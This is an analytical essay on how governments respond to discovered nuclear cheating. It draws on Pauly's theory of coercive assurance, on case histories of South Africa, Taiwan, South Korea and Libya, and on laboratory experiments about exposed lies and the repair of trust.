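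During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration published its intelligence on the Soviet missiles. This won support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas. But the following year, an internal damage assessment led the director of the CIA to conclude that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978, Washington had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear-weapons programme. It kept them to itself, although officials recognised that publishing them would help other governments to act.

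A state can share its evidence without making it public by giving it to an international body that can keep secrets. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested this approach with new data on the intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

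The rise in sharing supports their argument more directly than the drop in suspected facilities, which could also have other causes. The agency gained wider powers after the 1991 Gulf War, and the end of the Cold War made joint pressure easier. The arrangement also gives influence to states with good intelligence services, because they choose which violations to report. An agency that relies on their tips may investigate their rivals closely while missing violations by their friends. A government accused on secret evidence will also find it harder to rebut the charge, even if it is innocent.

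### Using proof as leverage

Nutt and Pauly argue that the choice depends mainly on how much power the discoverer has over the wrongdoer. A discoverer with a lot of leverage has reason to keep its proof secret, because it can then blackmail the wrongdoer by threatening to publish, and let the wrongdoer save face by giving way quietly. A discoverer with less leverage is more likely to share the proof with a state that has more. If it distrusts that state's intentions, it publishes the proof to force action.

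The threat to publish runs into Pauly's assurance dilemma, because it works only if the wrongdoer believes that compliance will buy silence. As an illustration, let X be the harm that exposure would do, C the cost of complying, and q the chance that the accuser keeps quiet afterwards. If refusal is sure to bring exposure, the wrongdoer complies when

C + (1 − q)X < X

which simplifies to C < qX. If exposure would cost 100 and compliance 40, the wrongdoer must see more than a 40% chance that the secret will hold. After publication the harm is done, and the accuser needs some other threat, such as sanctions.

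Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, goes further and sees value in letting the wrongdoer deny that it did anything wrong. Much nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses. This helps states hide weapons programmes, but it also helps them abandon those programmes, because a leader can shut a plant without admitting at home or abroad that it was meant for bombs. Drawing on interviews and on archives from the IAEA, the United States and apartheid South Africa, Pauly argues that inspectors may get more compliance if they do not challenge such denials directly. He accepts that poor knowledge of past work can make later verification harder.

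Denial can also weaken a public accusation. PoliSciData's *How Denials and Excuses Shield States From International Backlash*, a summary of survey experiments, reports that the political damage to an accused government depends less on the facts than on the competing messages that follow. An accuser who publishes evidence to shame the other side therefore also has to give a more persuasive account than the other side does.

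American and British officials privately raised the issue of biological weapons with Moscow in 1990, and in 2003 they privately showed Libya some of their intelligence. The cases of South Africa and Taiwan show what private handling can achieve over a longer period, since the first quiet settlement failed in both.

### South Africa from the test site to the admission

In the 1970s South Africa dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert for a nuclear test and claimed to be drilling for water. Soviet satellites photographed the site in July 1977. On 6 August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter about it in a private letter and pointed out that the Americans had the means to restrain South Africa. Two days later the Soviet news agency announced that South Africa intended to test a weapon. Moscow had little leverage over South Africa, so this sequence fits Nutt and Pauly's theory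 well.

Washington confirmed the finding and confronted South Africa in private. The US ambassador warned the foreign minister, Pik Botha, of very serious consequences if South Africa tested a nuclear device. The South Africans denied everything and asked for proof, and the Americans then showed Botha 10 to 12 photographs. Carter wanted to prevent a test, not to get a confession. "If they have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so," he wrote on a memo. He also wrote "no—Assure no test" beside a recommendation from his adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski to learn as much as possible about the programme.

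South Africa dropped the test and pledged that it had no plans for nuclear explosives, as Carter had asked, and he announced the pledges on 23 August. But South African leaders did not intend to keep them. They hid the programme more carefully, approved plans for an arsenal in 1978 and 1979, and had a first device by the end of 1979. The CIA judged afterwards that the pressure had worked, and it seems never to have found the building where South Africa kept its bombs.

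Keeping the matter private made it easier for the United States to accept such a limited promise from South Africa. In May 1981 Botha told President Reagan that South Africa did not want to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because speculation about a South African bomb was a useful deterrent. Reagan said the argument had not occurred to him. He agreed to supply fuel for a power station, and Botha promised only that South Africa would not conduct a nuclear test without first consulting the United States.

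Public pressure probably would not have done better, because South Africa's leaders expected punishment whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Governments were also demanding an end to apartheid, and that demand had become hard to separate from the one about the bomb. In 1977 the IAEA's Board removed South Africa from its seat under a resolution that condemned apartheid, and the Security Council imposed an arms embargo.

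The nuclear issue became more closely tied to apartheid in the 1980s. In 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto and passed sanctions against apartheid that included a ban on nuclear trade. The same year, an American envoy told Botha that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. There were strong reasons to punish apartheid, and few governments would have stopped doing so in exchange for a signature on a treaty. But tying the two issues together meant that South Africa could get little relief by giving up the bomb alone.

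F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided to give way on both. He wanted to end the country's isolation, but he also had motives that had little to do with foreign pressure. The Soviet threat was fading, and white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government elected by the Black majority. So the case cannot show that room for denial caused South Africa to disarm, though it did shape how the country disarmed.

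Officials knew that inspectors would probably find traces of weapons-grade uranium even after three years of cleaning. They proposed to admit the enrichment and deny the weapons, and de Klerk agreed. South Africa took its bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed some records. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and then gave the IAEA a declaration that listed several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium without mentioning bombs. The government made only this partial admission because it was afraid. Waldo Stumpf, a senior nuclear official, later explained that the government thought the world would treat South Africa as another Iraq.

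The IAEA's inspectors understood that so much uranium might have come from a weapons programme, but South Africa had no duty to declare what it had been for. The inspectors concentrated on whether any of it was missing. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf recalled. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, audited the records of uranium transfers between the enrichment plant and the weapons factory, and confirmed in August 1994 that the weapons had been dismantled.

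The inspectors had worked for about a year and a half without being told about the factory. The delay did limited harm because the uranium and the records of where it had gone still existed. Iraq's secret destruction had left inspectors there with much less to measure. An accuser can more safely let the other side stay silent about a programme's purpose than about how much material it produced. Even in South Africa, the agency could not conclude until 2010 that no significant amount was missing, largely because it had to measure the contents of every waste drum.

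### Taiwan's two quiet settlements

Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence, which gave Washington far more leverage than it had over South Africa. In September 1976, after the IAEA had found suspicious work, Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, pledged that Taiwan would not reprocess spent reactor fuel, the step that extracts plutonium. According to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016), inspectors caught Taiwan the next year trying to use spent fuel outside its research reactor in violation of safeguards. The United States then demanded more verification, the dismantling of the plutonium facilities and the return of American plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

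Taiwan meanwhile kept up its denials, and its cabinet declared publicly that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons while American officials applied pressure in private (Taipei Times, 2007). Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, describes the American effort as a "successful, mostly secret, campaign". The success lasted about a decade, until Taiwan again tried to build a secret plant for separating plutonium in the late 1980s.

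This time Washington had an informant inside the programme. Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and senior nuclear engineer, had worked for the CIA since 1984 and had photographed sensitive documents. The CIA took him and his family out of the country in January 1988, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Chiang, who was by then president, died the same month, and the Reagan administration put its evidence to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. David Albright, an expert on the programme, says that Chang supplied evidence that Taiwan "couldn't deny". Within months, the research reactor had shut down, and American specialists had dismantled the plutonium plant and overseen the removal of irradiated fuel and heavy water.

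The United States did not take the matter to international bodies, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), but it failed to keep the matter secret. By 24 March the New York Times had reported both the secret plant and Chang's part in exposing it, according to a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Taiwan still denied any plan to build weapons. It could apparently tolerate the press coverage as long as Washington did not demand a confession.

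Keeping the matter private probably had a second benefit. China had threatened to use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and an official American accusation might have given Beijing a justification. But the Americans lost Chang as a source, since he could not go back and the Taiwanese authorities issued a warrant for his arrest. The earlier failure also shows the risk of accepting a private promise while the other side still has the means to break it. In 1988 the Americans made sure that Taiwan lost the reactor and the fuel as well as the plant.

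Peter Tzeng used declassified files to study American pressure on Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s. The files show that officials relied on concrete sources of leverage to get nuclear deals cancelled. Few accusers have that kind of leverage, and Tzeng argues that the United States no longer does. Without it, a private approach may only warn the other side to hide things better.

### South Korea and the charge of favouring allies

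South Korea also settled quietly in the 1970s. In 1975 the United States found that South Korea was moving towards a nuclear weapon. American officials spoke privately with possible suppliers and let newspapers know of their concern. They also threatened to cut loans for South Korea's nuclear industry and $225 million in annual military aid. In 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a reprocessing plant, and then suspended its formal weapons programme.

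South Korea's case in 2004 was different because the government reported its undeclared experiments itself, and the IAEA Board criticised them without finding the country non-compliant. Such restraint can encourage other governments to report old work, since they see that disclosure need not get them referred to the Security Council. It also spared South Korea a formal verdict on experiments that Goldschmidt considers significant but less worrying than the conduct of Iran or Libya.

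The drawback was that it set a precedent others could use. Goldschmidt notes that Iran has tried to exploit the agency's inconsistent reporting of violations, including the cases of South Korea and Egypt. Iran did not have to prove that the Board was protecting an American ally, because nobody could point to a clear rule that explained why one undeclared experiment led to a finding and another did not.

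The Board's treatment of Libya suggests a way to avoid this. The Board could have handled South Korea the same way, making a finding but reporting it to the Security Council only for information. If it had applied one public standard to every violation and shown leniency only in the penalty, it could still have rewarded governments for coming forward, and Iran would have had less to complain about.

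## In what order should pressure and assurance come?

Once an accuser has decided who will see its evidence, it can either open with a threat and explain later how the other side can escape punishment, or calm the other side's fears first and keep the threat in the background. Governments talk much more about threats than assurances. Pauly found that US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain, on average, 13 times as many threats as promises to hold back if the other side complies.

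### How often threats work

Threats have a poor record. Pauly collects three success rates for the United States and one for stronger states in general, and each measures something different:

- **18%** comes from Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan, who in 1978 studied American uses of the armed forces for political ends, short of war.
- **29%** comes from George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), and amounts to two clear successes in seven cases.
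- **31%** comes from Robert Art's 2003 work on coercive diplomacy, which USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, defines as using threats or limited force to change what a state or group does.
- **36%** comes from Sechser, in *Militarized Compellent Threats* (2011), whose data cover military threats between 1918 and 2001. It is the success rate of states that outspent their targets on defence.

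The measured success rate depends a good deal on which cases are chosen. In a talk that USIP summarised, Art put American success over the previous 12 years at only 20%, and warned that success is hard to define because governments change their goals along the way.

Pauly's own count for nuclear programmes is much higher, at 15 successes in 21 attempts, or 71%. But he counts any nuclear concession made under pressure, even if it did not last, so South Africa's decision to call off its 1977 test is a success although the country went on to build bombs. Five of the 15 concessions in his list have an end date, and counting only the other ten lowers the rate to 48%. Several of those ten came from American allies or from new states that had inherited Soviet weapons, and a hostile government with a secret programme may be less likely to concede.

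### The coercer's second choice

The usual explanation for failure is that the target thinks the coercer is bluffing, or thinks it can bear the pain. Pauly believes this leaves out half of the target's problem. His decision tree has four steps:

1. The coercer sees behaviour it dislikes and decides whether to make a threat.
2. The target concedes or defies.
3. If the target defies, the coercer punishes it or backs down.
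4. If the target concedes, the coercer again chooses whether to punish it or hold back.

Simpler models end when the target concedes, on the assumption that peace follows. Pauly adds the fourth step, the coercer's choice whether to hold back after a concession, because targets consider that choice before they decide whether to concede. He calls the stated or implied promise to hold back "coercive assurance."

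The earlier formula for threats to publish evidence assumed that the accuser never bluffs. A more general version, which is not Pauly's own, drops that assumption. Let P be the harm the punishment would do, and C the value of what the target would give up. Let r be the chance of punishment if the target defies, and a the chance of punishment if it concedes. The target concedes when

C + aP < rP

which is the same as (r − a)P > C. A threat therefore gets its force from the gap between r and a.

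Suppose that P is 100, C is 30, r is 60% and a is 10%. The gap is worth 50, which is more than C, so the target concedes. The coercer then moves troops to the border and persuades other governments to join it, which raises r to 90%. But the target reads these steps as preparation for a war that will come whatever it does, so a rises to 65%. The gap is now worth only 25, which is less than C, so the target defies the threat even though it has become more believable, a problem known as the assurance dilemma.

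A harsher punishment can make up for some of the lost assurance. If P were 200, a gap of 25 percentage points would be worth 50 and the target would concede again. Pauly accepts this, saying that targets take bigger risks to avoid worse pain. But if r and a are equal, no punishment is harsh enough to make the target concede.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 came close to that limit. Hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 per computer, but made little effort to unlock the files of people who paid. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid, just over 0.1%. Some of the others presumably had backups, but few had reason to think that paying would help.

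### Why targets expect punishment anyway

Some coercers are insincere. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. A coercer may also punish a compliant target to frighten others. When Cambodian forces seized an American ship in 1975, Henry Kissinger wanted air strikes to go ahead even after the crew's release.

Pauly is more interested in coercers who mean what they say. He gives three reasons why their targets may still expect punishment, and a remedy for each.

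The coercer may tie **several demands to one punishment**, so that giving way on one brings no relief, as with apartheid and the bomb in South Africa. A new quarrel can have the same effect. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees under a deal that gave it access to $6 billion of its frozen money through Qatar. Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel before Iran had drawn on the money, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze it again. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own punishment, which the coercer can lift separately. This also suggests that the coercer is sincere, because it has to decide which demands matter most and defend that choice at home.

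There may also be **several coercers**, and a deal with one may not bind the others. In 1757 a French general agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave in safety. His Native allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it by the deal, attacked the retreating column. A legislature can also be one of the coercers. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. The remedy is to restrain these potential spoilers, compensate them or keep them out of the talks.

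Finally, **conceding may reveal something new**, as Iraq's disclosures did after Hussein Kamel's defection. The coercer may then raise its demands or give up on bargaining. Pauly proposes that the coercer show the target what it already knows, so the target can see how little a confession would add.

The first two remedies are difficult for the United States because its sanctions are easier to impose than to lift. Between 2009 and 2019, the Treasury's sanctions office added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. Pauly suggests giving sanctions an expiry date, so that relief does not require a politician to reward an enemy in public. He also suggests setting up a separate office to deliver relief.

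Other evidence is less favourable to Pauly's theory. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses a data set of every compellent military mobilisation and verbal threat by a US president since 1970, drawn from more than 124,000 archival documents. Its results cast doubt on several theories of how such signals work, including theories about assurances. Pauly's theory could still be right, because it concerns what targets believe, and American documents record mainly what the US government did and said. But his own evidence comes from four cases, chosen partly because they had good records. Assurance probably mattered in those cases, but there is less reason to think it generally decides whether threats work.

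### Osgood, tit-for-tat and coercive diplomacy

The American psychologist Charles Osgood wanted reassurance to come first. In 1962 he proposed a scheme for the Cold War called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small concessions and explains their purpose. It carries them out on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites the other side to reciprocate. The concessions should be easy to check and too small to endanger the side making them. If the other side reciprocates, the next concessions can be larger. If it tries to take advantage, the first side retaliates in a limited way. Osgood thought that each superpower read hostility into whatever the other did, and that only sustained voluntary concessions could change this.

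Tit-for-tat also begins with cooperation, but it punishes cheating much sooner. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the rule famous around 1980, when it won his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate. After discovering a violation, a player following tit-for-tat punishes right away, which takes the profit out of cheating, and forgives as soon as the cheater complies, which gives the cheater a reason to stop.

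Concealment makes the rule hard to apply, because a player has to see the other's last move to copy it. If a government hid a plant for ten years and closed it a year ago, its accusers may want to punish it for the ten years, while it expects credit for the last one. Mistakes are also a problem, because if one of two tit-for-tat players wrongly thinks the other has cheated, the two go on punishing each other in turn.

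Coercive diplomacy, a term that Alexander George coined, combines threats with inducements. In its strictest form, the coercer states a demand, sets a deadline and threatens punishment. The coercer can add an inducement if the threat looks too weak on its own, or if the target needs to show that it gained something by giving way. Pressure usually comes first, because a target under no pressure may take the inducement and ask for another.

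Pauly objects that this approach confuses inducements with assurances. An inducement is a benefit for complying, while an assurance is a promise not to inflict harm. In the formula, an inducement lowers C, so a large enough inducement could in principle make up for weak assurance. But a target that does not trust the coercer to stop punishing it has little reason to trust the coercer to deliver a benefit.

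During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba, and his brother secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found in Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept the pledge without the missile trade. Pauly concludes that the pledge mattered more than the trade.

He advises coercers to send the threat and the assurance together. He rejects simply softening threats until the target feels safe, since the target might then decide that it could refuse.

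### Libya from the Lockerbie deal to the dismantling

Libya is a good test of these recommendations because the same ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, faced several combinations of pressure and assurance over more than 20 years. He began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1970. Libya joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, but between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate and declared only 1,000 of them to the IAEA.

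Force did not change Qaddafi's mind. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 and hit one of his homes, he said that the Arabs needed an atomic bomb to defend themselves. Pauly argues that pressure failed in these years because the United States wanted Qaddafi gone and no concession would have satisfied it, rather than because of the assurance dilemma.

The first breakthrough with Libya came from separating the demand for two bombing suspects from the demands over its weapons programmes. In December 1988 Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing all 259 people on board. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered an end to UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the two suspects for trial, while American sanctions stayed in place over the weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, the Security Council suspended the UN sanctions,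 and secret talks with the Americans and British began the next month.

The talks stopped before the 2000 US election because Washington feared leaks, and they resumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American threats now carried more weight, but Libya expanded its nuclear programme. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid between $100 million and $200 million for an enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

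The decisive bargaining took place in 2003:

| Date | What the United States and Britain did | What Libya did |
|---|---|---|
| March | They agreed to talk, and later that month invaded Iraq. | Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam approached MI6, the British intelligence service, about "clearing the air". |
| April to August | CIA and MI6 officers held three meetings with Libyans in Europe. | Libya asked for non-aggression pacts and other guarantees, but made little progress towards a deal. |
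| Early September | The officers met Qaddafi in Tripoli. | He said he wanted to "clean the file", but angrily denied having banned weapons. |
| Early October | They removed centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, and on 7 October privately showed Libya their proof. | Libya agreed to let experts visit. |
| 19–29 October | Their experts made a first visit. | Officials revealed more about missiles and chemical weapons, but claimed that the nuclear work was for power. |
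| 20 November | They handed over a recording of Khan talking to the head of Libya's nuclear programme, and a message from President Bush. | Libya agreed to a second visit. |
| 1–12 December | The experts returned. | Officials admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over warhead designs. |
| Mid-December | American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Qaddafi. | Qaddafi tried to postpone the announcement and asked for assurances, then went ahead. |
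| 19 December | Bush and Blair publicly welcomed the decision. | Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. |

By September 2004 everything Libya had bought from Khan's network had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006.

Both governments worked hard to keep the talks secret from anyone who might disrupt them. Bush had the CIA handle the talks because he thought it would keep the secret better than the State Department. John Bolton, a senior official who had wanted to name Libya as part of the "axis of evil", learned of the deal only after the announcement. He knew about the *BBC China* and had planned a press conference to celebrate the seizure, but the CIA's director stopped him. The Americans also kept the talks from Israel, which had aircraft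 capable of attacking Libya. The secret nearly came out at the first meeting, in a Geneva hotel, when the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room. A British officer hurried to steer the Libyans to another floor.

The table also shows how closely Libya's admissions followed the evidence it was shown. Sharing that evidence risked exposing an informant. The CIA warned its informant inside Khan's network that seizing the parts would probably make Khan suspect a mole.

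No single recommendation fits the whole Libyan sequence. Sanctions and the risk of attack put pressure on Libya from the start. Assurances came before each important admission, while the main rewards came after Libya had begun to disarm. When the Libyans asked early on for non-aggression pacts, the Americans and British told them to give up the weapons first. This differs considerably from GRIT, in which one side makes concessions before the other has done anything.

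Tit-for-tat fits the exchange of suspects for sanctions relief, but not the response to the *BBC China* shipment. Libya was still importing centrifuge parts seven months after it had asked to talk, and strict tit-for-tat would have required punishment. The two governments took the parts and kept quiet, so Libya lost little beyond the parts. Iklé thought a response this mild could not deter cheating, and he was probably right in general. But in October 2003 the aim was to get Libya to admit what it had, and a public accusation might have ended the talks.

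### Did the Iraq war decide it?

The Bush administration gave the war much of the credit. During the 2004 election campaign, Vice President Dick Cheney often reminded audiences that Libya had made its announcement five days after American troops captured Saddam.

The capture cannot have produced the deal, because Libya had already admitted its nuclear aims and handed over the warhead designs. The capture nearly delayed the announcement. The claim that the invasion itself frightened Qaddafi is harder to dismiss. Libya made its approach before the war began, but Qaddafi had been able to see the build-up for months. He was certainly afraid of the Americans. According to his foreign minister, he said, "They implicated Saddam Hussein and they want to implicate us too."

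Pauly argues that fear without assurances made Qaddafi more cautious about confessing. Each time the threat rose sharply (after September 2001, the invasion of Iraq and Saddam's capture), Libya kept its programme or asked for assurances. This pattern gives the argument some support, but a frightened leader might well keep buying centrifuges while he negotiates, to have more to trade or something to fall back on.

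Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock offered a broader explanation in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005). They compared three phases of American policy from the 1980s onwards and found that pressure succeeded only in the last, when it met three conditions. The United States was asking Libya to change its policies and no longer sought to overthrow its government, each side's concessions depended on the other's, and the American threats were credible. Jentleson and Whytock also stressed Libya's domestic troubles, which gave part of its elite a reason to want sanctions lifted. Pauly's figures support this point. In 2003 Libya was pumping half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed.

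Pauly agrees that dropping the demand for Qaddafi's removal made a deal possible, and he treats the pressure as real. He adds that Qaddafi denied everything in September 2003 and confessed in December, and that the evidence the Americans and British showed him in between can explain the change. Sanctions, oil output and the war in Iraq can explain why he wanted a deal that year, but they cannot easily explain why he confessed when he did.

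Even so, the seizure of the *BBC China* put pressure on Qaddafi as well as reassuring him. It showed him that he could no longer hide the programme, and the American and British governments could have published their proof at any time. Seif al-Islam later said that their discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father of their good faith. But he said this when Libya was trying to improve relations with both countries, and no Libyan archive is available to confirm it. Most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from American and British participants, who had reason to praise their own diplomacy.

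Qaddafi may also have been giving up less than it appeared. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, describes the nuclear project as closer to a plan than a programme, because Libya lacked the expertise to finish it. Pauly replies that Qaddafi spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and that Libyan leaders believed they were only a few years from a bomb. If Braut-Hegghammer is right and Qaddafi knew it, he was giving up little, and weaker assurances would have been enough.

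### What the intervention of 2011 did to such assurances

In March 2011 the United States, Britain and their allies intervened in Libya's civil war after the Security Council authorised them to protect civilians. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October. Pauly regards the intervention as a broken assurance.

The charge is clearest against Britain, which had signed a joint letter with Libya in June 2006 promising that neither would use force against the other's territory or political independence. The United States had put no such promise in writing, but William Burns, who led the earlier talks, recalled telling the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change. Bush had also said publicly that leaders who gave up such weapons would find a path to better relations. Defenders of the intervention can answer that nobody had promised to stand by while Qaddafi attacked his own people.

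The 2003 bargain barely came up when President Obama and his advisers debated what to do. By Obama's account, a few younger staff members worried that Iran and others might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons for protection. The discussion moved on to the benefits of supporting democratic protests. The advisers faced an immediate threat to civilians, and the harm to future disarmament talks was distant and hard to measure.

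Qaddafi did get more than seven years of better relations, so the assurance held in the short term. Pauly thinks targets care most about that period, because conceding makes no sense if punishment follows at once. But a government that gives up weapons for good also has to think about the longer term. In the earlier example, P was 100, C was 30 and r was 60%, and the target conceded because it put a at 10%. If it concludes from Libya's fate that a later quarrel over something else adds 25 percentage points to a, the gap between r and a is worth only 25, which is less than C, so it defies.

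Separating the demands had worked in 1998 by making each promise narrow enough to believe, but a promise about weapons offers little protection in a dispute about human rights or a civil war. By 2011 Qaddafi had also given up the programme he had once hoped would deter an American attack.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal had been a way of disarming the country before attacking it. The statement is weak evidence that the intervention changed North Korean policy, because North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and had reason to justify keeping them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, less than four years after Qaddafi's death, so the Libyan precedent had not made such assurances worthless. But Iran, unlike Libya, kept the ability to enrich uranium.

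## What do negotiation experiments show about lies that are found out?

In 2003 Libya faced sanctions, the example of Iraq and secret proof of its own purchases together, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one. In a laboratory, psychologists can reveal a lie to some participants, hide it from others and keep everything else the same. Most of their participants have been students bargaining over a few dollars, so the results are better evidence of how individuals react to a lie than of how governments do.

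### Punishing an exposed liar

Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, had 220 students play four rounds in pairs, always with the same partner. One player, the proposer, offered the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. The sum was $27 in the first round, then $47, $25 and $13. If the responder accepted, the two split the money as proposed. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a fallback payment of $1 to $5.

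The players could send each other messages. In many pairs the responder did not know the total, so the proposer could pretend it was small. Proposers used deception in about 14% of all rounds, mostly by lying outright. After the second round, the experimenters told some of the uninformed responders the true totals, but not the others.

In the third round, responders who had learned of a lie accepted only 36% of the liar's offers, while those who had been deceived without knowing it accepted 79%. The exposed liars made slightly more generous offers, averaging half of the money, compared with 45% from the undetected liars. A responder who refused half of $25 got the $5 fallback instead of $12.50. Responders who knew about a lie earned an average of $6.45 in that round, while those who didn't know they had been deceived earned $11.05.

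Iklé worried that governments would not make sacrifices to punish a country that had cheated them. These students made such sacrifices voluntarily. But the comparison is based on only 11 liars who were exposed and 14 who were not. If two more of the 11 responders had accepted, the acceptance rate would have risen from 36% to 55%.

Most exposed liars did little to repair the damage. They raised their offers slightly more than liars who were not found out, but the difference could have been due to chance, and only a handful of proposers apologised. Responders who had discovered a lie refused far more offers than those who had not, but they gave little warning, since both groups voiced doubts around 20% of the time. A government that judges the damage by how much the other side complains could underestimate it, as these proposers did.

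### What restores trust after a lie

A lie usually comes with some other bad behaviour, and the victim may be reacting to that instead. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the two. In each of seven rounds, their 262 participants received $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

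The partner was fictitious and returned the same amounts to everyone: nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before the first two rounds, the partner also sent half of the participants messages falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent each participant a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or nothing.

The table shows how much each message changed the share of participants who passed the money, in percentage points, as estimated with Schweitzer and colleagues' model. The last row combines two of their estimates.

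| Comparison | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lies, compared with no lies | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise, where there had been no lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Apology, where there had been no lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Promise, after earlier lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |

The lies worked at first, persuading more people to pass their money in the second round. By the third round the two groups were equally wary. As the partner began to behave well, participants who had not been lied to recovered their trust, and the others fell further behind. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. They are extrapolating from a session of an hour and a half, but the gap was still growing near the end. The lost trust costs both sides money. With no promise or apology, the pair's long-run earnings in the model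 were $12.28 a round after lies and $16.72 without them, out of a possible $18.

A promise from a partner who had not lied restored trust quickly, although good behaviour alone restored nearly as much by the sixth round. The same promise did little if the partner had lied. In a survey at the end, participants rated their partner's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. A partner who had lied and then promised to reform scored 2.65, while one who had neither lied nor promised anything scored 3.48, even though both had returned the same amounts throughout.

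The apology had no clear effect on whether participants passed their money. Schweitzer and colleagues caution that it was short, offered no compensation and did not explain the behaviour. A fuller apology might have worked better.

Trust was easier to recover in this experiment than it often is in practice, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. They could see the partner behave well without risking anything. Inspections can give governments the same opportunity. Iraq, by contrast, destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and so got almost no credit for doing what the Security Council had demanded.

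### Dishonesty or incompetence

An accused party also has to decide whether to apologise or deny the charge. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, argue that the better choice depends on whether the accusation concerns honesty or skill. People tend to treat a single dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character, because they assume honest people never act dishonestly. They are more forgiving about a failure of skill, because they know competent people sometimes perform badly.

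In the first study, 200 business students watched a video of a job interview with an accountant whose former employer said she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she did not know the tax rules, and others heard that she had understated the income on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

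The apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and the denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern was strongest in the students' view of her integrity (a standardised coefficient of 0.44, where zero would mean no effect). It was weaker for their willingness to hire her (0.20) and to give her responsibility (0.14). It did not appear in their view of her competence or in a general measure of their willingness to take risks with her.

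The second study, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the accountant was guilty or innocent, and found the same pattern. Students generally trusted her less if the ruling contradicted what she had said, so a false denial did hurt her on average. But when she was guilty of deliberate cheating, students rated her almost as highly on most measures if she had denied it as if she had apologised. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more, or punish lying more. If an accuser treats a confession as harshly as an exposed lie, a government has the same reason to deny everything.

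The tax return was equally wrong in every version, so the framing of the charge matters a great deal. When Hans Blix suggested in 1991 that the Iraqis might have misread the resolution, he in effect offered to treat a deliberate omission as a mistake. On this evidence, Iraq was unwise to refuse such a valuable offer. But the same evidence suggests that a government that lied would also benefit from blaming bad record-keeping, so inspectors need independent signs of intent, such as those that Carlson and Goldschmidt list.

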